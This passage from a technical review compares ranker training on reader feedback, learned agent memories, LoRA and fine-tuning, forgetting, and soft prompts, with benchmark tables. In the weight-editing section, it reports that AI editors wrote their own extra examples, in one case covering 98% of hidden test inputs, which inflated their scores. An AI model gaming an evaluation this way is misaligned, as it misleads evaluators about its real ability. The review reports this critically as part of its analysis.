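After each draw, the frozen reader answers the question from the passages drawn so far. The reward for that answer is the sum of three parts. An exact match with the reference answer adds 1. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, adds between 0 and 1. The third part is 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response and −1 if it doesn't. The total ranges from −1 for a response that shares no words with the reference answer to 3 for an exact match.

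An easy question would earn a reward of 3 with almost any passages, so a high reward doesn't show that the ranker chose well. RRPO therefore subtracts a baseline, the reward the reader earns on the same question with the original ranker's top passages. If the original ranker's passages lead to a wrong answer (−1) and the new draw leads to a right one (3), the last passage drawn gets an advantage of 3 − (−1) = 4. If both lead to the right answer, the advantage is zero. Earlier draws also get credit for later comparisons, with a weight that shrinks by about 6% per draw. Reinforcement learning systems often train a second network to predict the baseline, but Wu and colleagues found this ineffective because the rewards jump between a few values.

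The last step changes the ranker. Let A be the advantage after rescaling, and ρ the probability of a draw under the new ranker divided by its probability under the original. Training increases

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. When a draw worked well, making it more likely improves this quantity, but only until the draw is 20% more likely than it was under the original ranker. A further penalty discourages the two rankers from drifting apart overall. These limits protect a good ranker from noisy rewards, though they may also be one reason why the gains are modest.

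The team trained four small rankers with a 7-billion-parameter reader, Qwen2.5-7B. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one article, and the reader received three passages for each. AmbigNQ questions are Natural Questions reworded to remove ambiguity, and the reader received five passages for each. Each cell shows the score before and after RRPO training.

| Ranker | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, F1 | AmbigNQ, exact match | AmbigNQ, F1 |
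|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (keyword order) | 24.23 | 35.42 | 20.33 | 32.18 |
| qwen3 | 17.03 → 18.43 | 25.71 → 27.73 | 31.17 → 32.52 | 42.87 → 45.17 |
| bge | 28.06 → 28.12 | 40.46 → 40.76 | 31.37 → 32.37 | 45.01 → 45.87 |
| jina | 28.09 → 29.26 | 40.65 → 42.16 | 32.27 → 32.86 | 45.53 → 46.20 |
| gte | 28.24 → 30.03 | 41.23 → 43.22 | 35.51 → 36.56 | 48.55 → 49.67 |

Every score rose slightly, and the largest gain in exact match was 1.79 points. The 0.06 gain for bge on HotpotQA is probably noise, since repeated training runs of the gte ranker varied with a standard deviation of 0.09. Adding an ordinary gte ranker to keyword search had already gained 4 points on HotpotQA and 15 on AmbigNQ, so training with the reader's answers looks like a small further improvement. Even with this training, qwen3 still did much worse on HotpotQA than plain keyword order.

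The training seems to help more when the search is better. In one test, a language model first wrote a draft passage for each question, and the search used both the question and the draft. This alone raised F1 on HotpotQA from 35.42 to 41.78. Sorting the results by relevance with the ordinary gte ranker then raised F1 only to 42.06, while the RRPO version, which sorts them by how much they help the reader model, reached 44.10.

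The rankers also worked with readers they hadn't trained with. The gte ranker trained with the 7-billion-parameter reader raised the exact match of a 14-billion-parameter reader from 31.83 to 33.26 on HotpotQA. Training with a 3-billion-parameter reader gave almost the same result, 33.09. Wu and colleagues also report gains for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. As with the ranker trained on the smallest GPT-2, a small reader can apparently replace a large one during training, which saves money because each training question needs several reader calls. The transfer also suggests that much of what the ranker learned was not specific to one reader. The gains shrank on unfamiliar questions. On another set of multi-article questions, exact match rose from 26.87 to 27.68 with five passages but fell from 26.46 to 26.36 with three.

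Nobody trained the same rankers on relevance labels from the same questions, which is the biggest gap in this evidence. Wu and colleagues say they had no relevance labels for their 100 candidates, and that labels from another collection would have made the comparison unfair. But they had the answers, so they could have labeled the passages using the AI21 team's rule. Without that comparison, some or all of the gain could come from training on HotpotQA and AmbigNQ questions rather than from the reader's feedback.

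Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, also used the reader's answers, but aimed for a different target. Their selector looks for sets of passages that make a question hard but possible. For each set, the reader answers several times, and p is the fraction it gets right. The main part of the reward is

min(p/c, (1 − p)/(1 − c))

With c = 0.5, this reaches its maximum of 1 when the reader is right half the time, falls to 0.4 when it is right 80% of the time, and is zero when it is always right. A shop would not want its assistant to work from passages chosen this way, but they make sense as practice material. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the reader on the selected passages and then discarded the selector.

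The full method averaged 39.1 exact match over seven question sets, compared with 28.0 for the untrained reader with an ordinary ranker and 31.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. Tests on three of the sets suggest that most of the gain came from training the reader. The full method averaged 44.2 on those sets, compared with 42.2 without the selector's training and 36.8 without the reader's. Because the method uses a ranker to help fine-tune the reader, its results don't count in favor of leaving the reader frozen.

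### The success of an agent's tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether a piece of text was useful, and often there is no reference answer to compare with. The ranker then has to learn from whether the task succeeded. For agents, the text usually comes from a written memory of past tasks, like the one in the simulated-bank experiment.

In *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a planner model divides a research task into parts, and another model carries them out with search engines and other tools. The system stores past tasks as cases, each containing the task, its plan, and whether the plan worked. The simple version retrieves the cases whose tasks are most similar to the new one. The learned version retrieves the cases with the highest Q(s, c), a small two-layer network's estimate of the probability that the agent will succeed at task s when given case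 c. Each finished task becomes another training example for the network, labelled 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Stored cases seemed to help a great deal. On a collection of seven question sets, they raised the share of answers that a language model judged correct from 72.2% to 80.4%. On three sets that had contributed no cases, the gains were 4.7 to 9.6 points. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need many steps and tools, the system scored 87.9% on the validation tasks with three attempts, and 79.4% on the hidden test tasks.

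The learned values contributed much less. In a five-round experiment on the seven-set collection, the agent finished at 84.47% with no stored cases, 84.85% with cases chosen by similarity, and 85.44% with cases chosen by learned value, a gain of 0.59 points over similarity. The agent without stored cases had started at 78.65% in the first round, so most of the improvement over the five rounds did not come from case memory.

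Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, use no network for the values and attach a number directly to each memory. Retrieval has two stages. The program first discards memories whose tasks aren't similar enough to the new one and keeps the closest few, typically five. It then ranks these by

(1 − λ) · similarity + λ · Q

and puts the best three into the prompt. Both quantities are in standard deviations from their average, and λ = 0.5 worked best. A memory that is one deviation above average in similarity and one below in value scores 0. It loses to a memory of average similarity that is one deviation above in value, which scores 0.5.

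After the task, every memory that was in the prompt gets the same kind of update:

Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

Here r is the result and α is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, chosen for illustration, a memory with a value of 0.5 that succeeds (r = 1) rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. If the next task fails (r = 0), the value drops to 0.55 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.55) = 0.495. Over many uses, the value keeps fluctuating around the memory's average success rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that its variance is eventually at most α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single result. For a memory that succeeds 70% of the time, this allows a standard deviation of about 0.1. The values can therefore separate good memories from bad ones, but they can't reliably separate a 70% success rate from a 75% one.

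Agents repeated the same tasks for ten rounds on five benchmarks covering coding, computer administration, databases, a simulated household and expert questions. By the last round, MemRL averaged 77.2%, MemP (a memory system that learns no values) 73.6%, and agents with no memory 63.1%. On new tasks from four of the benchmarks, with the memory fixed, MemRL averaged 79.4%, MemP 76.6%, plain similarity search 76.5% and agents with no memory 70.9%.

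Success rates also rose with the learned values, from 21.5% for the lowest values to 88.1% for the highest. This could reflect easier tasks rather than more useful memories, because a memory that the program retrieves mainly for easy tasks will have a high success rate whether or not it helps. All the memories in a prompt also share the credit for a success, so a useless one can gain value from appearing next to a good one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this second problem.

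*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested MemRL again, with less favorable results. On new tasks from five benchmarks, MemRL averaged 53.2%, slightly below MemP at 53.7%. Plain similarity search averaged 51.4%, and the model without memory averaged 48.5%. On GPQA, a set of expert science questions, MemRL answered 97% of repeated questions correctly and 61% of new ones. As in the simulated bank, success on repeated tasks is weak evidence of success on new ones.

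MemQ tries to fix a different weakness: MemRL credits a memory only for tasks in which it was in the prompt, but an old memory may have helped the agent with a task whose record later proved valuable. MemQ tracks which memories were in the prompt when each new one was created, and passes part of the credit back along those links. A memory d links back from the ones in the prompt receives a share of (γλ)ᵈ, where γ and λ are constants that control how quickly credit decays with each link (λ has a different role here than in MemRL). With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, a memory one link back gets 45% of the credit and a memory two links back gets about 20%.

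MemQ's approach comes closest to training on long-run success, and it seems to help. MemQ averaged 56.2% on the new tasks, 2.5 points above MemP. When Liao and colleagues stopped credit from travelling back, scores on new tasks fell by 8.6, 4.4 and 4.9 points on the three benchmarks they checked. The 8.6-point drop is less certain because scores on that benchmark varied by almost 3 points between runs. MemQ led the best alternative by less than one point on multiple-choice questions, where earlier work offers less to reuse.

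A system can also learn from task results how much to retrieve, and when. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, added a small table of learned values to an existing memory system. The system uses the table to choose a deeper search, a new query, a stored plan or no retrieval, depending on the situation, such as whether the agent keeps repeating an action. With GPT-4.1-mini, average success rose by 2.6 to 4.2 points, and the model processed 11 to 24% fewer tokens.

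### Whether the learning adds anything

Many of these gains are around a point or two, so a skeptic could argue that the learning does nothing, that any reasonable text would have helped about as much, and that the rest is luck in choosing which version to report. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) found exactly this in a related problem, in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*.

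The researchers wanted a frozen model to predict how a particular person would classify a news article or rate a product. In their method, the model follows an instruction to write a short profile of a user from the user's past choices, and the profile goes before each question. A program started with a handwritten instruction, the seed, and repeatedly had the model rewrite it based on the model's mistakes on 40 training users. The program kept the version that did best on 30 other users. The researchers then tested that version on 200 new users for each task.

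They also ran the whole process again with the histories swapped between users, so the model wrote each training user's profile from a stranger's choices. This training could not teach anything about adapting to a person. The ratings column gives the average error for ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, where a lower error is better.

| Text in front of the question | News categories, accuracy | Ratings, average error |
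|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Profile of a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Profile, seed instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Profile, evolved instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Profile, instruction evolved on mixed-up users | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| 20 of the user's own past examples | 79.0% | 0.250 |

The evolved instruction did no better than the seed, and the difference between real and mixed-up training was within the noise. Without these two controls, the method would have looked successful, because it beat having no profile by 12 points on news categories. Retrieving the user's own past examples did best. Its lead over the evolved instruction could be chance on news categories but was clear on ratings, probably because a short profile loses detail about how generously someone gives stars.

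Byrne and colleagues conclude that the score guiding the rewriting did not depend on whether a profile belonged to the right person. This conclusion seems a little too strong. Mixing up the histories changed the score by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +11.7. That interval includes the difference of 8 points or more between the right profile and a stranger's in the final test, so thirty users may have been too few to reveal a real signal.

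The result also doesn't carry over directly to rankers. The evolved instruction is the same for everyone, whereas a ranker makes a new choice for each question, and the winning method here was itself a way of selecting text. But a ranker study can go wrong in the same ways, so it should include at least these comparisons:

- **The same ranker before training.** This is the equivalent of the seed. Wu and colleagues included it, and it is why the 0.06-point gain for bge is visible at all.
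- **The same ranker trained on shuffled feedback.** For each question, the program would assign the rewards to the wrong passages and leave everything else unchanged. If the ranker improved anyway, the reader's feedback was not the cause. For agent memories, shuffling results among tasks of similar difficulty would help show whether high values only reflect easy tasks.
- **The same ranker trained on cheap labels from the same questions.** Whether a passage contains the answer is enough. This would separate the effect of the reader's feedback from the effect of extra practice, which the RRPO results can't do.
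- **Plain similarity search with the same amount of text.** In the Memento experiment this came within 0.59 points of the learned values, and in the personalization study it won.
- **New questions and several training runs.** The 36-point gap on GPQA shows how much repetition can inflate a score. For gains of about one point, a single run can't distinguish a better ranker from a lucky one.

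## The case for changing the weights

With retrieval, a ranker has to choose the right text for every question, and even then the model may misuse it, as agents in the simulated bank did. A change to the weights applies to every input without a ranker, including questions nobody foresaw. It also takes no room in the prompt, whereas a model has to process a page of rules again in every conversation.

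A stronger claim is that training can create behaviour that no available prompt brings out. Frozen models provide some evidence for this. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) that a model fresh from pretraining often needs a carefully built prompt before it will answer a plain question. Developers fine-tune the model so that users don't have to write one. A model's ability to follow a refund policy in its prompt therefore comes partly from fine-tuning. Harmon and colleagues think such training mostly brings out what the model had already learned. That may be right, but the ability is equally useful to a shop whether it is new or was previously out of reach.

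### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which puts no limit on what can change, but the computer has to hold several extra numbers for each weight during training. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this way at 1.2 terabytes. The developer must also store another 350-gigabyte model for each new task.

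Their alternative keeps each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 32, B is 4,096 × 32 and A is 32 × 4,096. Each has 131,072 numbers, so LoRA trains 262,144, about 1.6% of the number in W. The product BA is the same size as W, but its rank can't exceed 32, so it can shift the layer's output in at most 32 independent directions.

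B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. After training, the developer can add BA to W once and run the model at its original speed, or keep BA separate and swap it for another. In one GPT-3 setup, the file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

LoRA often performs almost as well as full fine-tuning. For *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every case. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. It did worse when the dataset held more than the added matrices could store, and when the researchers applied it only to the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had. LoRA's best learning rate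 was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate is likely to mislead.

### Learning from examples and from results

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the answers. For a question x and a demonstration answer y*, training reduces

−Σ log p(y*ₜ | x, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁; θ)

where the sum runs over the answer's tokens. If the shop's model gives "No" a probability of 0.1 as the first word of its reply about the kettle, that word adds 2.30 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.11. Every prediction follows the correct words so far, so the model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

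Reinforcement learning on outcomes, which RRPO used to train rankers, can also train the answering model if a program can check its answers. The baseline here is the average reward over several attempts at the same question. Suppose the model tries the kettle question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage A of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training then reduces the average of −A · log p(y | x; θ) over the attempts y. The method needs no written demonstrations, which makes it attractive for mathematics and code, where checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

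If all four attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training therefore relies on answers the model already produces occasionally, whereas a demonstration can show it an answer it would never have produced. Right-or-wrong marks also carry little information. Thinking Machines assume that each mark supplies one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable parameters, far more than the number of bits, and in their experiments it did as well as full fine-tuning.

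### How much training erases

The main objection to changing the weights, and a large part of the case for frozen models, is that training a model on one task damages its performance on others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe.

For *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the benchmark scores as the new skill improved, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. The best predictor of the drop in benchmark scores was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. A simple curve based on this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in the drop.

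Shenfeld and colleagues tested why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, using a small image network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When the researchers chose the labels closest to what the network already produced, it forgot even less under supervised training than under reinforcement learning. The algorithm seems to matter less than whether the training answers resemble the model's existing output. In reinforcement learning they do so automatically, because the model generates them.

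Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that training on ordinary demonstrations can also do little damage if the developer uses a lower learning rate and smaller batches. With a 7-billion-parameter model, these settings reduced the gain in tool use by 1.03 points, about one question on the 97-question test, and preserved 9.27 points elsewhere. The table shows changes in percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, with losses averaged over nine areas that include coding, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests.

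| New task | How the researchers chose the settings | Gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | gain and loss together | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Science | gain alone | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Tool use | either way | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Bar-exam law | either way | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar-exam law | loss of no more than 2 points | 7.3 | about 2 or less |

Gentle training removed most of the problem for science and tool use, but not for law, where limiting the damage meant giving up two-thirds of the gain. Training settings may not fully explain the results in the easier cases either, since Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and still found a gap on their smaller model.

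Most of the damage was in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores fell relatively little. *Aletheia* (2026) reports that ten models lost at most 2 points on MMLU after LoRA training, but this is less reassuring because MMLU is multiple-choice. One of the largest models also scored 22.7% both before and after training, which is slightly below chance, so its score had little room to fall.

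Evidence is mixed on whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, though many developers use it partly for that reason. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA did forget less, and traced the forgetting that remained to a few strong new directions in the weight matrices, which researchers can scale down after training with little harm to the new skill. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six parameter-efficient methods and found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. But *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about equal forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), where the new material was official clinical guidelines, full fine-tuning lost 1.9 to 4.7 points on unrelated tests and LoRA lost more.

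Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, offer a plausible explanation. An influential 2024 study had compared LoRA and full fine-tuning, each at the learning rate where it learned the most. When Liu and colleagues tried a range of rates on GPT-2, every LoRA model had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The option of switching BA off is still LoRA's more dependable protection against forgetting.

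Forgetting in models that companies release also looks milder than the experiments suggest. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the versions they came from, question by question, because an average score can stay the same when a model forgets one president and learns another. They also corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, worse for questions about culture and general knowledge, and usually smaller in larger models. For training on worked reasoning, they saw no clear difference between supervised and reinforcement learning, which seems hard to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' result. These were finished products whose makers had presumably tuned them with some care.

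Forgetting therefore seems to be small when the new answers are close to the model's existing outputs, or when the developer trains in small steps and tests old skills along with new ones. The testing need not be extensive. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, testing three of the nine areas was enough to pick the same settings as testing all nine. Developers can also penalize the model for drifting from its original outputs. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that this greatly reduced forgetting without preventing the new learning.

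### Training on new facts

A model can learn a new fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning from retrieval using invented countries and capitals. They first trained one copy of a 410-million-parameter model on 1,000 of these facts as plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B." They trained another copy on the same facts in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and a command. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all as plain statements.

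Both copies correctly completed more than 99% of the new facts tested when the prompt was "The capital of X is". When the prompt was in list form, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements got 0.0% right and the other got 97.7%. Neither copy had been trained on the list form. Training the statement-only copy on the new facts for four times as long left its score on the list form at zero.

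The missing facts were in the weights. When Jang and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations just before the answer, the first copy's score on the list form rose from 0 to 92.1%. Early practice with currencies instead of capitals gave 90.0% on that form, and even practice with wrong capitals gave 63.9%. The model had apparently learned how to respond to a kind of request and could then apply this to facts it encountered later. Practice helped less with "X's capital is", where it raised accuracy only from 3.9% to 16.5%.

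A current assistant has been trained far more on answering questions than these small models, so the gap should be narrower. Even a somewhat newer model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 60.3% on the list form without the added vector. But a shop that trains its assistant on the refund page, then tests it with sentences from that page, will learn little about how it will answer customers.

### Turning a document into a weight change

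Context distillation trains on answers to questions instead of on the document's own sentences. The model answers many questions with the document in its prompt, and a copy without the document learns to give the same answers. If c is the document and θ_c the copy's weights, training reduces

KL(p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ_c))

averaged over the questions x. For the refund page, another model could write the questions, so the shop wouldn't need any human demonstrations. In a variant described in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the copy writes the answers itself and training pulls its probabilities toward those of the model that has the document. The copy then gets practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

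The same idea can reduce forgetting. In self-distillation fine-tuning, a copy of the model with a demonstration in its prompt guides the training of another copy without one. Joshi and colleagues found that this method raised scores on bar-exam law by 26.7 points and lowered them elsewhere by 5.4, a larger gain and a smaller loss than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Distilling each document separately is slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network, with 309 million parameters, to read a document and output a LoRA for it in less than a second. On a standard reading test, a 2-billion-parameter model using these LoRAs scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in its prompt. Answering a question about a 128,000-token document took less than 50 megabytes of extra memory with the LoRA and more than 12 gigabytes with the text in the prompt.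 But the model only had to recall a single number in this long-document test, and its accuracy began to fall beyond about 40,000 tokens.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest generator, which produces the weight changes for all layers together instead of piece by piece. It beat earlier generators but did worse than a model that reads the document. These methods seem most useful when many people ask about the same long text and some lost detail is acceptable.

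They also weaken the claim that a weight change needs no ranker. A shop with fifty thousand pages could train all of them into one LoRA, or keep one LoRA per page and load the right one for each question. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) takes the second approach, so it again needs a component to find the right item in a collection. The argument that a weight change applies to every conversation is strongest for things that nearly every conversation needs, such as a tone of voice.

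### Editing weights by hand

All of these methods use gradients to find the new weights or to train the network that generates them. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had four leading models directly rewrite the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, without computing gradients. Each editing model received 16 examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, translating English words into French or adding seven to a number. It could read and overwrite any of the small model's 494 million parameters and run the small model up to 50 times. The small model then had to do the task with no examples in its prompt.

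Across six tasks, the unedited model scored 0.3% without examples and 89.3% with 16 examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the same examples gave 86.5% when it changed all the weights, 87.9% with LoRA and 88.2% with a rank-one change to a single matrix. Some editors ran out of turns before finishing, so the table gives two accuracy figures for them.

| Editor | Runs finished | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs |
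|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The finished runs match both fine-tuning and examples in the prompt. If unfinished runs are also counted, as the editor left them, Opus 5.5 falls below all the fine-tuning methods, which always finish. Gemini's row also depends on a higher limit of 150 turns, because it finished only one of six runs with 80.

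The editors also had the advantage of prior knowledge of the tasks, and in about half the runs they wrote extra examples of their own, which in one case covered 98% of the hidden test inputs. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the 16 examples, only Gemini stayed close to fine-tuning, with a score of 85.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.0%, and Fable 5.1 scored 79.5% on the one set of examples it tried.

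In most runs the editor measured how the 16 examples shifted the small model's activations, then wrote that shift into the weights. The neatest edits used a few units in a feed-forward layer. One part of each unit detected the "Input: … Output:" layout of the test prompts, and another added the shift. Fable 5.1 typically changed 8,512 numbers, or 0.002% of the model.

This detector helps explain the main weakness, which is sensitivity to the prompt's wording. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy with Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while examples in the prompt still gave 89%. The rank-one fine-tuned model fell to 48%, so gradient training had the same problem to a lesser degree. Telling GPT-6 Astra that four wordings would count towards the score raised its average on those four from 32% to 78%. On five further wordings it scored only 20.9%, about as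 poor as the fine-tuned models, while examples in the matching wording gave 79.9%. As with the invented capitals, what the models learned was tied to the form in which they learned it.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, some weight edits worked better than examples in the prompt. When asked how many letters a word has, the model scored 85.7% with 16 examples in its prompt, 52.8% after LoRA training and 100% after Gemini's edit. When asked for a word's last letter, it scored 68.5%, 77.5% and 99.3%. Gemini had worked out the answers from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary and written the rule into the weights. This is the closest the study comes to showing behaviour that a prompt could not bring out, although nobody tested a prompt that described the task in words.

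These edits were no longer small. The one for word length changed 7.06 billion parameters, most of the model. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the word-length edit scored only 16.2%, while putting examples in the prompt scored 98.4%. An unfinished last-letter edit scored 99.3%, but it raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 4.8 to more than 10,000, which made the model useless for anything else.

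## The case for learned vectors instead of text

Training the weights can damage a model's other abilities, and a text prompt can only contain tokens from the model's vocabulary. People who favor learned vectors hope to avoid both problems. A model can process any vector of the right length, even one that matches no token. Meta's LLaMA-7B has 32,000 tokens, each represented by a single point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so almost all the vectors it can process match no token.

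Vectors are also easier to optimize than text. Someone improving a text prompt has to swap one word for another and test the result, because words can't change by small amounts. A vector can change by any amount in any direction, and the gradient shows which direction makes the right answer more probable. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer. This means no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. The result concerns the worst case, so good prompts may still be easy to find in practice, and gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best vectors either.

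Counting gives a stronger argument. Suppose a language has only three words, and the prompt, the question and the answer are one word each. There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign an answer to each question, but only three possible prompts, so prompting can produce at most three of those assignments. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, built a transformer in which one well-chosen vector can select any such assignment, however large the vocabulary. They also tested a real model, LLaMA-7B. Using each of its 32,000 tokens as the whole prompt gave 24,426 different continuations. By adjusting a single vector instead, they found 46,812 and did not exhaust the possibilities.

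Yu and colleagues extend the limit to text prompts of any practical length. For some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers through such prompts. But their theorem assumes one prompt for the whole task, so a system that picks new text for each question, as a ranker does, has more freedom.

### Training a prompt

The simplest method is prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors for Google's T5 model. In the largest T5, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so they trained 409,600 numbers per task and left the model's 11 billion weights unchanged.

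On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning did worse than fine-tuning on small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. The largest model did well even with a single trained vector, and for most models, using more than 20 vectors added little.

Prompt tuning also beat text prompts by a wide margin. With a soft prompt, a T5 model less than 1/220 the size of GPT-3 outscored GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt. The comparison is uneven because GPT-3 saw only a handful of examples, while the vectors had learned from full training sets. Still, a soft prompt has the advantage that it can learn from any number of examples without growing longer.

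Before freezing T5, Lester and colleagues trained all its weights for another 100,000 steps on ordinary text, a tenth as many steps as in the original pretraining. They did this because pretraining had taught T5 to fill gaps in text marked with special placeholders, and it tended to produce those placeholders in its answers. Without this extra training, several mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer label. A soft prompt seems to depend heavily on what the frozen model already does well.

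Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021, places trained vectors at the start of the input to every layer. This makes it more flexible than text prompts and soft prompts. A soft prompt can reproduce any text prompt by copying the vectors of its words, and a prefix can reproduce any soft prompt by copying the vectors the model would compute from it at each layer. But text prompts can't reproduce every soft prompt, and soft prompts can't reproduce every prefix.

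### A new soft prompt for every input

A single soft prompt works less well when a model must handle many different tasks. Levine and colleagues found that one set of vectors trained on 55 datasets performed worse than fine-tuning, probably because the best vectors for different tasks lie far apart. They instead used a small network to generate a new soft prompt for each input, a method called input-dependent prompt tuning.

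The input first goes through a small frozen T5 encoder of about 110 million parameters, which has its own trained soft prompt. The encoder produces one vector per input token, and a trained attention network turns these into a fixed set of 400. A final matrix converts each vector from 768 numbers to the 4,096 that the main model uses. The main model, AI21's J1-Large with 7 billion parameters, then processes the 400 vectors followed by the original input. Training changes about 25 million parameters, all outside the main model, compared with 1.6 million for an ordinary soft prompt of the same length. The extra network adds about 1% to the running time.

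The team compared this system with T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same 55 datasets. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers.

| Type of task | T0++, fine-tuned | J1-Large, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 84.6 | 91.9 |
| Paraphrase identification | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Questions answered from memory | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Sentence completion | 49.3 | 49.6 |
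| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Topic classification | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Inference between sentences | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| Extracting answers from a passage | 28.5 | 26.0 |
| Summarization | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Writing text from structured data | 57.9 | 50.7 |
| Average over all datasets | 61.6 | 61.9 |

The averages are nearly equal, a good result for a smaller model with less pretraining. The generator also trained on only about half as many examples as T0++. But the frozen model did worse on summarization, extraction and writing from data, where the answer has to be copied or composed from the input. Its largest gains were on tasks with a few fixed labels. The vectors may be more useful for specifying the task than for improving performance on a difficult one, although T0++'s different architecture could also explain some of the pattern. Both systems had trained on most of the datasets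 in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well they handle new tasks.

The generated prompts adapted to the input. On a scale where 0 means two vectors point the same way, prompts for two examples from the same dataset with the same task wording differed by about 0.03. Rewording the task raised this to 0.07, and switching datasets to 0.17.

### Passing text or vectors between two passes

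Levine and colleagues also compared text and vectors more directly, on the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model. The model had to answer Natural Questions without documents. With a trained soft prompt and a single pass, it scored 21.6% exact match on the test set.

In the text version, the first pass produced 16 candidate answers, which were listed after the question. A second pass, with a soft prompt trained for this step, gave the final answer, and exact match rose to 23.4%. In the vector version, a small trained network converted the first pass's output vectors into input vectors for the second, with no text in between, and exact match was 26.0%.

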